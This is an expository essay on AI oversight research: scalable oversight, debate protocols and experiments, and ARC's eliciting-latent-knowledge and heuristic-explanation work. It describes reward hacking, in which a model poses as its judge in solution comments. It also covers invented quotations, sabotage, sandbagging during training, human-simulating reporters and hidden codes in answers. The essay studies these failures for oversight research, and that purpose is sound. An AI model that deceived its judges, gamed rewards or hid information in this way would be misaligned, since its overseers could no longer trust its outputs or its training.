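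Ren and colleagues' figures show that GPQA and QuALITY mostly measure ability, but they don't show that the methods tested on them contribute nothing beyond ability. Bowman and colleagues used a single model and compared people who had its help with people who did not. A correlation across 26 models doesn't measure that difference. Ren and colleagues make much the same distinction about the Brier score, a measure of how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. They accept that it may be fair for comparing techniques on one model, but call it highly misleading for comparing models.

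The criticism does apply when someone reports higher accuracy on one of these datasets as progress on oversight. It applies partly to PGR, which subtracts the supervisor's performance and divides by the gap. This removes some of the effect of ability, but larger students still recovered more of the gap on the language tasks, and less of it on chess.

Naming an agenda after a broad aim has the advantage of encouraging researchers to compare rival methods. Bowman and colleagues listed several that could be tested by sandwiching, including debate, ordinary conversation with a model, and recursive reward modelling, in which people judge a model's work with help from AI critics they have trained in the same way. Someone who works on "scalable oversight" has more reason to ask whether a simple chat would do as well as a debate than someone who works on "debate" and could easily spend years improving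 debates.

So far, though, researchers have mostly made such comparisons within their own experiments. The name gave them a common question, but they have measured their results differently. Bowman and colleagues reported accuracy against experts, Burns and colleagues reported PGR, and Engels and colleagues reported Elo ratings. There is no obvious way to convert one of these measures into another.

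The term is also so broad that almost any use of a model as a judge qualifies. *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models* (2024) counts training on AI feedback as scalable oversight, including Anthropic's Constitutional AI, which Lambert classifies under RLHF. This method makes feedback cheaper, so it is a reasonable answer to the 2016 problem. Counting it as an answer to the 2022 problem would require evidence that the model judges correctly where people can't check.

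Companies have good commercial reasons to want cheaper feedback now, whereas supervision of superhuman systems is worth most to them later. Burns and colleagues said an advantage of their approach was that success would also make today's models easier to align, so it would be useful before superhuman systems exist. This near-term benefit helps explain why companies support much of this research themselves, but it also makes their support weak evidence of which problem a project addresses. Comparing how the same overseer performs with and without the technique gives better evidence, provided that the test includes questions the overseer can't answer alone.

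## Debate, named for a procedure between two AI systems

Suppose a person asks an AI system where to go on vacation. One copy of the system, Alice, says Alaska. A second copy, Bob, says Bali, which is warmer. Alice objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them can say nothing more that would change the person's mind. The person then picks a winner without having compared every destination.

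*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced a way of training AI systems whose work people can't judge directly. All three authors were at OpenAI, and Christiano and Amodei had worked on RLHF the year before. The title includes both an aim, AI safety, and a technique, debate, but the field kept only the technique as the agenda's name.

Debate is a zero-sum game between two AI systems. Both see a question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Training makes each system better at winning. The finished system can then answer questions without holding a debate.

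The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues hoped that, if this is true, training would settle at an equilibrium in which both players tell the truth as convincingly as they can and neither can win more often by changing only its own strategy. Honesty at this equilibrium was the agenda's original success criterion.

### What a weak judge can decide

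The main argument for debate comes from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a program H that runs reasonably fast and answers yes or no. They then gave the judge more and more help:

1. The judge answers the question q alone, and the verdict is H(q). This works for problems the judge can solve, a class called P.
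2. One system offers a solution x, and the judge checks it with H(q, x). A completed sudoku is hard to find but easy to check. Problems of this kind form the class NP, and Irving and colleagues compared this step to RLHF.
3. Alice offers x, and Bob looks for a reply y that makes the judge reject it. Alice wins if she has an x that survives every possible y.
4. Alice and Bob take more turns. If longer questions get more turns, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

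Counting prime numbers shows how a judge can settle a question without doing most of the counting. There are six primes among the numbers from 0 to 15. Suppose Alice says there are seven. She has to say how many are in each half, and she claims four below 8 and three from 8 to 15. The first count is right, but the upper half has only two primes, so Bob disputes that count. Alice splits the upper half again, and at least one of her new counts must be too high. After four splits she is claiming that 15 is prime, and the judge can check that it isn't. For a billion numbers, the debate would take about 30 splits. The judge would only have to do simple addition and test one number at the end.

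*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) counts how many bits of a transcript a judge must read to decide correctly, and concludes that very few are enough even for complex tasks. This result addresses the 2016 version of scalable oversight, in which the scarce resource was human time.

Bob can only point to the correct half if he knows how many primes it contains. The proof assumes he does, because it gives both players unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues said that these arguments were analogies and that they didn't expect real systems to solve every problem in PSPACE.

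### Six pixels of a handwritten digit

No language model in 2018 could hold a useful debate, so Irving and colleagues tested the idea on images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. They trained a small network, the judge, to recognise a digit from a few randomly chosen pixels. Two players who could see the whole image then took turns revealing pixels to the judge, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. The liar won if it could convince the judge of any of the nine false digits.

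| Pixels shown | Judge with random pixels | Debate, liar may change its story | Debate, liar names its digit first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

With four pixels, most of the improvement came from making the liar commit to one digit. This fits the theory, in which a debate can be short because each side has to stick to a single line of argument.

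The experiment didn't test whether training leads to honesty, because the players weren't trained. They chose their pixels by searching through possible games with full access to the judge. Irving and colleagues also decided in advance which player would lie. They reasoned that if honesty beats every lie, a player trained to win would become honest. So even in the first experiment, they measured how often the judge was right and treated that as evidence about the equilibrium.

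Later in 2018, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* raised two doubts about debate that experiments with handwritten digits can't settle. It questioned whether telling the truth is still an advantage when a statement is hard to fact-check, and whether people can judge debaters who are much better than they are at persuasion and deception.

### The obfuscated arguments problem

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported tests in which people played all the parts. Dishonest debaters kept finding loopholes, so the researchers repeatedly changed the rules. When debaters evaded questions, the new rules required them to state explicit claims. Some debaters used an ambiguous phrase and later chose whichever meaning suited them, so the researchers let the opponent cross-examine a saved copy of the debater that had no information about which part of the argument the debate had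 moved on to. Because a debater could keep returning to the same question, the researchers also began deducting points for choosing the next topic.

None of these rules helped against what Barnes and Christiano called obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know that the conclusion is false but neither can find the mistake. Their simplest example asks whether RSA-2048, a number of 617 digits, has any prime factors. A quick test shows that it does, without showing what they are. The dishonest debater says that there are no factors below some number X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't say which without factoring the number, which nobody knows how to do in a feasible time. If the debate moves to one of the claims, the dishonest debater splits it again.

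The dishonest debater can also claim that the honest debater's argument, a proof that the quick test works, contains an error somewhere. Suppose each argument has 1,000 steps and only the dishonest one has a false step, just one. A judge who checks one step at random will find no error in the honest argument and has a 99.9% chance of finding none in the dishonest one.

Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would fool anyone, since a judge could learn that factoring is hard. But as far as they could tell, they could build similar arguments for every physics question they were studying, including ones about an iceberg and a ball on a string. They concluded that it had been "overly optimistic" to hope that debaters could lead a judge through an argument too large to check. An expert can also be right for reasons that no layperson could follow step by step, such as instinct built over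 years of experience.

This was a clear negative result, and the agenda's name helps explain why it was possible. A procedure has rules, so someone can follow them and still defeat their purpose. Nobody could break "scalable oversight" in this way, because the name doesn't specify a procedure. Still, the protocol Barnes and Christiano broke was already quite different from the one Irving and colleagues had proposed.

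### Prover-estimator debate

One response was to stop splitting arguments up. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), the honest side can win with a limited amount of computation, but the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form a person could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a computation may be short for an AI system but far too long to write out in steps a human can judge.

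*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) went back to splitting arguments but gave the two players different jobs. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks one and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. The debate continues with that claim, and human judgement decides the last round. Alice earns points in proportion to Bob's error, but only if she got its direction right.

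Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, exactly one of them false, and neither player knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks one and says Bob's number is too low, she gains 0.1 when the claim is true, which happens nine times in ten, and loses 0.9 when it is false, so on average she gains nothing. Bob now only has to give well-calibrated probabilities instead of finding the flaw, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that he can do so without much more computation than Alice uses.

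However, Bob can also defeat a true argument by doubting many of its steps a little. The protocol therefore works for honest provers only if their arguments are stable, meaning that small doubts about the parts add up to a small doubt about the whole. Suppose a drug appears to work in two-thirds of studies. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. In the worst case, then, a 25% chance of error in each makes the conclusion certain to be wrong. The stability number ρ is the ratio of these two probabilities, 100% to 25%, or 4. In a proof that needs all ten of its steps, a 10% chance of error in each step can make the conclusion certain to be wrong, so ρ is 10.

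An honest prover is guaranteed an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of rounds. With three rounds, this minimum is 1/256 for the drug argument and 1/10,000 for the proof, so delicate arguments give a very weak training signal. In the guarantee about Bob, the bound on his computation grows as 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in a round. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and more than a billion for ten.

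The prover must also know the answers to her subclaims. If she doesn't, or if she has no stable argument, the protocol rejects a true claim, which makes it less useful but not less safe. The guarantees hold on average over many questions, so they don't meet a worst-case standard, under which a single counterexample rules out a method.

In July 2026 a revised version of the paper corrected an error in the main theorem caused by a faulty definition of stability. The new abstract says that the protocol mitigates the problem, but the title still says "avoiding". Barnes had called the title a bit misleading in an online discussion of the first version. She admired the proof but doubted that the protocol handled the examples from 2020. Her question had been how to tell honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and this protocol rejects some of both. In a first practical test of the theory, another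 group trained language models to play the game by reinforcement learning, and the models didn't behave as the theory assumes.

### Consultancy and the experiments of 2022 to 2024

Because debate is a procedure, researchers can also compare it with other procedures. The usual baseline is consultancy, in which a single system argues for one answer and the judge can question it. Julian Michael, whose team introduced this baseline in 2023, described the experiment in a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*. The team hired half of New York University's debate team to argue over questions from QuALITY, the set of short stories that Bowman and colleagues had used. The human debaters could see the stories, but the judges couldn't. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies. Experiments a year earlier, with one or two rounds of argument, had found no significant benefit.

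In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models, which again had access to a story that the judge couldn't read. Debate raised the accuracy of language model judges to 76%, from 48% when they answered without help, and that of human judges to 88%, from 60%. Selecting debaters for persuasiveness made the judges more accurate. This was encouraging because training a model to debate also trains it to persuade.

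Having a story that the judge can't see is a particular kind of advantage, however, because the debaters know more than the judge but don't reason better, and they can settle a dispute by quoting the text. Later that year Zachary Kenton's team at Google DeepMind tested debate on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges ranged from the small model Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. Debate beat consultancy on every task, but it reliably beat a judge answering alone only where the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. Results on the other tasks were mixed.

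The comparison with consultancy also overstates debate's advantage. As *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out, these experiments assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believes the consultant is right 50% of the time. If the consultant chose its own answers and got 90% of them right, the same judge would be right 90% of the time. Consultancy in this form tests how well a judge resists a skilled liar, which matters for safety, but it gives little evidence about whether debate is better than ordinary advice.

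The digit experiment compared debate only with random pixels. Researchers who later reran it with consultancy, which uses a single adviser, found that consultancy became less accurate as the adviser got better at exploiting a fixed judge, while debate's accuracy held steady. But when they trained the judge on the pixels that players actually choose, consultancy did about as well as debate.

### Human and AI judges in 2026

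In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life or the history of supersonic aircraft, with no hidden text. All 507 human judgements came from people who had chosen between two statements beforehand.

| What people saw | Correct before | Correct after |
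|---|---|---|
| A debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| A debate, then a question on a related subtopic | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| A consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| A debate, with several judges and weighted voting | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate helped people judge more accurately, but consultancy didn't. However, the people who saw debates started out less accurate than chance, which left them more room to improve, and they ended up only moderately more accurate than chance. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carries over to related subtopics, but their own test gives no statistical support for that result. A supervisor who is right 58% or even 65% of the time is far from reliable enough to oversee a powerful system.

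AI judges were less consistent. GPT-5.2 went from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 went from 85.3% to 78.9%, a fall that could be due to chance. Having more AI judges didn't significantly help.

*When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, tested AI judges on code, logic and mathematics. Debate beat consultancy only when the judge was capable enough to follow it, as with Opus 4.6 arguing before Opus 4.5. Their paper, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), describes a different condition, that the critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Together, these conditions suggest that debate is useful only when the capability gap between the judge and the debaters is neither too small nor too large, which is awkward for a method meant for systems far more capable than their supervisors.

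### Training systems to debate

The 2018 proposal was about training debaters, but the experiments above did not train them, apart from some selection for persuasiveness. An early exception, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), trained debaters on QuALITY and found that judges became more accurate as the debaters got better at winning. Training consultants to persuade did not improve judges' accuracy.

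*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test so far. RLAIF is training by reward with an AI model as the judge. Alice, a Gemini 2.5 Flash model, attempted competition mathematics problems, and a weaker model judged whether the answers were right. In the baseline, Alice worked alone. In the debate version, Bob, the same model in another role, criticised Alice's solution before the judge decided. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

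Working alone, Alice learned to fool the judge. About 30% of the way through training, some 90% of her solutions contained comments in which she posed as the judge or as Bob. Her scores kept rising while her answers got worse. With Bob present, the judge remained about as reliable as before, and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak of 74.7%. Without him, it had peaked at 72.6% before falling. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate recovered about 45% of the gap between that figure and Alice's peak alone, by the same calculation that Burns and colleagues used for weak supervisors. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the two-point gain, because on tasks with no answer key nobody would know when to stop training.

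This is the best evidence yet that debate is useful in training, but the result depended on a word limit. In early runs without one, Bob wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time because length impressed the judge. Kenton and colleagues think that unless developers restrict the players, debate training will probably teach them to fool the judge. With a weakened judge, Bob started inventing quotations from Alice's work. In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, critics learned to agree with a solution at first and then attack it in their final turn, when nobody could reply.

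### The safety-case sketch

If debate worked as hoped, developers would still need further arguments before relying on it. In 2025 a group at the UK AI Security Institute that included Irving set these out as a sketch of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Their example is an AI system that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. The argument needs four claims to hold:

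- Training has made the system good at the debate game. A system that deliberately avoided trying certain strategies during training could undermine this.
- A system that is good at the game is mostly honest. This is where the theory belongs, along with evidence that human judges don't make systematic mistakes.
- The system stays about as honest once the company is using it. The sketch relies on continued training during use.
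- The setting can tolerate some errors, because debate is expected to leave a few. A single lie must not be enough to cause a disaster.

Most debate experiments, and nearly all the theory, bear on part of the second claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list two gaps there that their own protocol leaves open: systematic errors in human judgement, and debaters who hide information in their subclaims. They add that the full sketch "has a lot more holes to fill". The sketch is useful because it turns a question about a technique, whether debate works, into questions about a result, whether a particular system is honest enough for a particular job. An agenda named for its aim might have started with those questions.

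### From honest players to accurate judges

The success criterion has changed. Irving and colleagues wanted both players to be honest, and they let both give the same answer so that neither would have to lie. Most later experiments assign one side the wrong answer and count how often the judge rejects it. A judge can do well on this later test even if training would not keep the debaters honest. Suppose a judge is right in 88% of debates. If the other 12% have something in common, such as a confident tone, training will teach the debaters to produce more debates like those, and the judge's accuracy will fall.

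Kenton and colleagues used a third measure, the accuracy of Alice's answers. They had told Bob to confirm correct solutions. He often did early in training but almost never did by the end, because he earned points only when Alice lost. This result fails the 2018 criterion because Bob isn't honest, but it counts as a success by Kenton and colleagues' measure because Alice's answers, the ones people would eventually use, became more accurate.

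Researchers had good reasons for some of this drift. Nobody can observe an equilibrium directly, and models good enough to train in this way are recent. The 2024 self-play experiment used a reasonable substitute, tracking whether judges improve as debaters get better at winning. Comparing one protocol with a baseline is a weaker substitute. Barnes has argued that human judges should be well trained and that debate should have to give the right answer very reliably, not just beat a baseline by a statistically significant margin. None of the human experiments since 2020 has come close to that standard, except perhaps those in which debaters could quote from a hidden text.

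Researchers have used the name "debate" for different protocols, the same technique drift that happened with RLHF. Anthropic's version, described in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, trains the judge and drops the rule that a debate must narrow to a single point, which the complexity argument depends on. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Sam Bowman calls this line of work a fork of the 2018 idea. Prover-estimator debate keeps the word although Bob, the estimator, gives only probabilities, not arguments.

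Nearly all these versions have two systems with opposed interests, and the name may have had more influence on that feature. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) complain that debate experiments don't generalise to other protocols, and they offer a common test for comparing protocols. Researchers have mostly used consultancy as something for debate to beat and have made little effort to improve it. Kenton and colleagues did try two other ways of helping the judge, showing it pairs of solutions and making Alice number her steps, but both did worse than the plain baseline.

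In 2026 another group had two models cooperate. The models examined the evidence for conflicting claims together, and either reached agreement or identified the exact point on which they differed. Non-expert models that judged the result were right 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% after a standard debate. This is only one result, and cooperating models could agree on a convenient falsehood, which an opponent is supposed to prevent. But the experiment needed no technology that earlier debate researchers lacked, and it came eight years after debate was first proposed.

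Funding doesn't explain why researchers keep studying protocols in which AI systems oppose each other. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all employed people to work on debate, the UK institute funds outside research on it, and the charitable funder Coefficient Giving supported Elasky and colleagues. All of these organizations say they want reliable supervision of capable systems, which a cooperative protocol could provide just as well.

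## Eliciting latent knowledge, named for an unsolved problem

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the debate proposal, later concluded that the most severe difficulties would remain even if debate and similar techniques worked as well as possible. An AI system might still know things that neither its supervisors nor their AI assistants had worked out. In December 2021 Christiano's new nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), published a report on this problem, which it called eliciting latent knowledge (ELK).

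*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains the problem with an imaginary vault. An AI system operates the vault's locks, sensors and traps to protect a diamond, while the owner watches through a camera. Most of the system's plans are too complicated for the owner to follow. The system therefore relies on a predictor, a model that forecasts what the camera will show if the system carries out a given plan, and it picks plans whose forecasts look good to people. These can include plans that stop a burglar, but also plans in which the burglar takes the diamond and leaves a picture of it in front of the lens.

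More cameras would help only until the system found plans that made those show a false picture too. Christiano and colleagues instead wanted to use the predictor's knowledge that the picture is false, which it must have computed to forecast that picture correctly. This knowledge is latent because it affects the forecast without appearing in it.

### Two reporters with the same score

One could add a second output, called a reporter, to the predictor. The reporter would use the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" People would train it on cases where they are sure of the answer, such as recordings of a weak AI whose attempts at tampering are obvious, and hope that it also answers honestly in harder cases.

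Christiano and colleagues described two reporters that this training can't distinguish. The direct translator puts the predictor's internal information about the diamond into words. The human simulator predicts what a person watching the forecast video would believe and gives that as its answer.

| What happens to the diamond | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
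| It stays on its pedestal | A diamond | "It's there" | "It's there" |
| A burglar takes it in plain view | An empty pedestal | "It's gone" | "It's gone" |
| A burglar takes it behind a perfect fake | A diamond | "It's gone" | "It's there" |

The training data include only cases like the first two rows, because nobody watching could label the third correctly. If the labelers make a mistake, the human simulator even scores better, since it copies the mistake. Burns and colleagues later raised the same concern, that a strong model might learn to say whatever its human supervisors believed.

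### One counterexample is enough

Christiano and colleagues searched for a solution by playing a game. A builder proposes a way of training the reporter, and a breaker describes a situation in which that training would produce a dishonest one. The standard is worst-case, so the situation has to be possible but doesn't have to be likely. If the breaker wins, the builder has to start again. In the usual test case, the predictor reasons with a Bayes net, a diagram of variables with arrows showing which depend on which. Christiano and colleagues knew that real networks are messier, but thought it would be odd for a good method to fail in the tidy case.

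The breaker must describe a case in which the model understands the question, gives a plainly wrong answer, and "knows" that the answer is wrong. Christiano and colleagues had no formal definition of knowledge and didn't think they needed one yet, because every proposal so far had failed in cases where nobody would dispute what the model knew. A solution must also allow a system with an honest reporter to train with about as much computation, run about as fast, and predict about as well as a system without one.

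In one proposal, the builder suggests penalising reporters for each stage of the predictor's computation they read. Suppose the predictor makes its forecast in ten stages. By stage four it has computed that a burglar has put a screen in front of the camera, by stage seven that the burglar leaves with the diamond, and by stage ten exactly what the camera shows, including a rip in the screen that reveals the theft. The direct translator can answer after stage seven, but the human simulator needs the finished video from stage ten, so the penalty favours honest reporting.

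The breaker responds with a more careful burglar, who puts up a flawless screen and will take the diamond only if nobody can ever find out. After stage four it is certain that people will believe the diamond is safe, but whether it is safe depends on stage seven. A reporter can now save computation by stopping as soon as it has established either that the diamond is safe or that people will believe it is, and answering "It's there" in both cases. This shortcut never causes an error in training, where people are never fooled, and it sometimes saves a few stages. The proposal fails because the penalty favours a reporter that says the diamond is there even when the burglar has taken it.

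The other proposals fail in similar ways. Penalising complicated reporters doesn't work if the predictor is so large that translating its computations is more complicated than imitating a person. Giving people AI assistants to improve their understanding doesn't work if training a predictor uncovers facts more efficiently than any process people can follow. Checking the reporter's answers against one another looked more promising, but a dishonest reporter might learn to make its answers consistent.

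Christiano and colleagues chose this standard because they feared that a method suited to human-level AI could fail soon afterwards, leaving no time to find another. They could also test many ideas on paper in the time it takes to run one experiment. ARC has acknowledged that the approach may completely miss methods that exploit the structure of realistic models, since a method can lose the game even if it would have worked on every system anyone ever builds.

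Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution was possible, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year. The team expected to move significantly closer to a solution, or to a clear sense of why the problem was hard, by the end of 2022.

### What the prize paid for

In early 2022 ARC invited outsiders to play as builders for prizes of $5,000 to $50,000. Under the rules in ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a proposal could win at least $5,000 without solving the problem, as long as it survived every counterexample already published. The largest prize was for an idea ARC hadn't considered that either looked promising enough or took a new idea to break.

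ARC received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, split between 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each. Nobody won the top amount, and the problem remained open. ARC published counterexamples to the main families of proposals, which covered about 90% of entries, and said most entrants had explored approaches it had already considered.

Many entrants in ARC's contest suggested rewarding a reporter when its answers helped a second AI with some task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state, because true answers should be useful for that. But a dishonest reporter could convey the same information in code by varying the wording of its answers. ARC thought that such codes would essentially always be available, so it gave proposals that fell to this objection honourable mentions rather than prizes.

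Some entrants blocked the code by stripping out the wording or by requiring answers to agree with one another. To defeat these proposals, the breaker had to assume more about the world, for example that it contains details nobody can check, like events on the dark side of the moon. The reporter could then invent such details and use them as a new code. ARC considered the extra assumption substantial and awarded prizes. These proposals still failed, but in fewer possible worlds than proposals that didn't block the code.

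It is reasonable to reward a method for failing in a smaller set of worlds, but that progress is a poor guide to how much work remains. Nobody knows how many counterexamples are still to come, so a method that survives the first nine could be close to a solution or far from one. ARC also admitted that its scoring involved "many fuzzy judgment calls" and slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest.

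The prize was partly a way of finding people, and it succeeded at that. ARC said a major purpose was to support those who were learning the problem well enough to contribute. ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* lists Jacob Hilton, who won $10,000 for one proposal, shared $5,000 for another, and later became ARC's vice-president of research.

Mark Xu, who wrote the 2021 report with two others, later put the chance of a full worst-case solution at about one in three. Xu wrote that nine months of work had mostly ruled out a simple trick but had not revealed any core obstruction. One reader objected that it was a mistake to demand a worst-case solution. The reader argued that training data always fit many different models, so any solution has to assume something about a model's structure, which a method that must work for every model can't do. Xu had said that ARC was unlikely to relax the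 problem until it found a fundamental reason why the original was impossible, but ARC changed its approach instead.

### Heuristic explanations

Mathematicians often predict facts they can't prove by assuming that two things are unrelated unless there is a reason for a connection. For example, about one number in 21 near one billion is prime. If n and n + 2 were prime independently of each other, both would be prime about one time in 430. This chance falls so slowly as n grows that its sum over all n is infinite, so there should be infinitely many such pairs. The argument is convincing even without a proof. The assumption isn't quite right, because if n is odd then n + 2 is odd too. Accounting for connections like this one raises the estimate by about a third.

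Late in 2022 ARC published a paper on making this kind of reasoning precise, a problem it called central to its approach to ELK. ARC wanted heuristic explanations of neural networks, which would start by treating a network's parts as unrelated and then add the connections needed to account for the network's behaviour. Such an explanation could be as large and unreadable as the network itself, because an algorithm would use it and no person would need to read it.

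In the predictor's training data, the camera shows a diamond because there is one in the vault. A good explanation of the predictor's forecasts would include that reason. If a new plan led to a picture of a diamond for some other reason, the old explanation would no longer account for it, and an alarm would go off. ARC called this mechanistic anomaly detection. It might protect the diamond, though harmless novelties could also set off the alarm. But it replaces an honest answer with a warning that something is different, so the word "eliciting" had begun to fit the work less well.

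By October 2024 ARC had stopped pursuing most of the approaches in the 2021 report, and it published a list of obstacles to the new plan. The plan depends on every behaviour of a network having an explanation, so a single behaviour without one could make it fail. Explaining every behaviour would probably be too hard, so researchers must find a way to focus on those that could be catastrophic.

Another obstacle is that some facts, such as the relative value of a queen and a pawn in chess, may have no explanation beyond the data. If an explanation can assume such facts without explaining them, it is hard to say why it can't also assume that the model tells the truth when tested. An explanation that assumed this would be useless against a model that tells the truth only when tested.

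### Competing with random sampling

In 2025 ARC chose a more specific goal. Its *Competing with sampling* begins with a detector that marks each of a model's outputs as catastrophic or not. If developers could estimate how often catastrophic outputs occur, they could train the model to produce fewer of them. The usual way to estimate this is to run the model on random inputs and count, but that doesn't work for very rare events.

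Suppose the detector goes off only when three conditions hold at once, each of them holds one time in a million, and they are independent. The chance of a catastrophe is then

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

Someone who only counts catastrophes needs roughly 10¹⁸ samples to see one, which takes about 32,000 years at a million samples a second. Knowing about the three conditions makes it possible to estimate the probability of each separately and multiply them. This needs about three million samples in all, which take three seconds at the same rate.

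This estimate is right only if the three conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, catastrophes would happen one time in a million, which is a trillion times as often as estimated. A model that was hiding something might well link conditions that look unrelated, so an explanation has to account for how the network's parts affect one another.

ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that understanding a network is always at least as good as sampling it. For every type of network there should be an estimator that receives the network's parameters, an explanation of roughly the same length, a tolerance ε and a context c, which selects the question to answer. It has to meet three requirements. The first limits its running time to the order of

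(1/ε²) × (time to run the network once),

which is how long it takes to run 1/ε² samples. The second limits its error. If G is the estimate, μ the true average output and V the variance of the output, then on average over random contexts

E[(G − μ)²] ≤ ε² × E[V].

Sampling achieves the error required of the estimator in the time the estimator is allowed. With ε = 0.01, the estimator can take as long as 10,000 runs would, and if the output is "yes" half the time, the estimator's typical error must be no more than half a percentage point. The contexts prevent cheating, since with only one question the explanation could simply contain the answer.

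The third requirement is that the estimator be "mechanistic", which ARC has not formally defined. Roughly, the estimate may not rely on the assumption that unexamined inputs resemble examined ones. Suppose a crude analysis suggests that a network's average output is 0, and then a hundred inputs all give 1. Sampling would put the average at 1. Without a better explanation of the outputs, a mechanistic estimator would count those hundred 1s and keep its estimate of 0 for all other inputs. This is sensible for a program that might behave well on exactly the inputs its testers try, though it looks perverse for an ordinary one.

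The researcher who wrote the post first came to ARC as an intern in 2022. He or she said that progress in 2025 was the fastest since then, and credited most of it to the more specific goal. Before that, ARC had "no particular benchmark" for judging its progress or deciding when a method was good enough. This is one insider's impression, in a post that also advertises jobs, but it is rare direct testimony about how a change of goal affected a team. ARC sped up after it replaced an aim it could only argue about with one it could test. The speedup didn't come from adopting a method, since the new goal still leaves the technique open.

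The results support the claim up to a point. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied simple layered networks with random parameters. Their algorithm starts with a statistical description of the inputs and works out how each layer changes it, without running any inputs through the network. It tracks averages, how pairs of activations vary together, and more complicated relationships among three or more. They proved that, for a network with n units per layer, the algorithm can be faster than sampling by a factor of n when the required accuracy is high enough. With 256 units per layer and four hidden layers, it beat sampling by a factor of more than 100 in some tests. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project helped fund the work.

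These networks had never been trained, so they had no learned structure to explain, and the algorithm didn't need an explanation of them. AIcrowd, a company that runs programming contests, says that producing such methods for trained networks is "remarkably hard" and that existing ones break down as networks get deeper.

AIcrowd is running a second contest for ARC, which announced a prize pool of at least $100,000 for better estimates on random networks. Entrants submit a program that receives a network's parameters and a fixed computing budget. A leaderboard ranks the programs by their average squared error, so entrants no longer depend on anyone's judgement of whether a counterexample is new, as they did in the first contest. In June 2026, the networks grew from 8 layers to 32 and the total prize money passed $150,000 (AIcrowd, *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE*, 2026).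 But the rules in AIcrowd's *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is Now Open* allow any technique, including sampling, so someone could win without a mechanistic method. The contest also doesn't require a model to report what it knows.

### How far this is from the vault

ARC saw two problems with its plan to train models against a catastrophe detector. Catastrophes may be too rare to count, and a model smarter than the detector may fool it. The matching sampling principle addresses the first problem. The second is the tampered camera problem again, and *Competing with sampling* mostly sets it aside, although ARC believes its agenda can solve it too.

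In 2026 one ARC researcher published a personal overview, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*. It describes mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD), which was supposed to connect explanations to ELK, as "optional" and mostly set aside for now. The researcher wrote, "I can't even begin to articulate how MAD would work", and doubted that anyone else at ARC could. ARC had given even less attention to the question of what a model should be aligned to.

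The same overview identifies a gap in the main plan. A trained network's estimator will need advice about the structure that training created, and ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to provide it. Continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag". The plan also faces a theoretical threat, because most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that reading it reveals nothing beyond what running it would. If a network's parameters could be scrambled in this way, studying the finished network would be hopeless, so ARC plans to watch structure appear during training.

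The principle keeps some of the 2021 report's ambition, because it is supposed to hold for every possible setting of a network's parameters. So far, ARC has proved only results that hold on average over random parameters. By the 2021 report's standard, this is not yet a candidate solution, because it gives no way to train a reporter and a breaker could object that the proofs don't cover trained networks.

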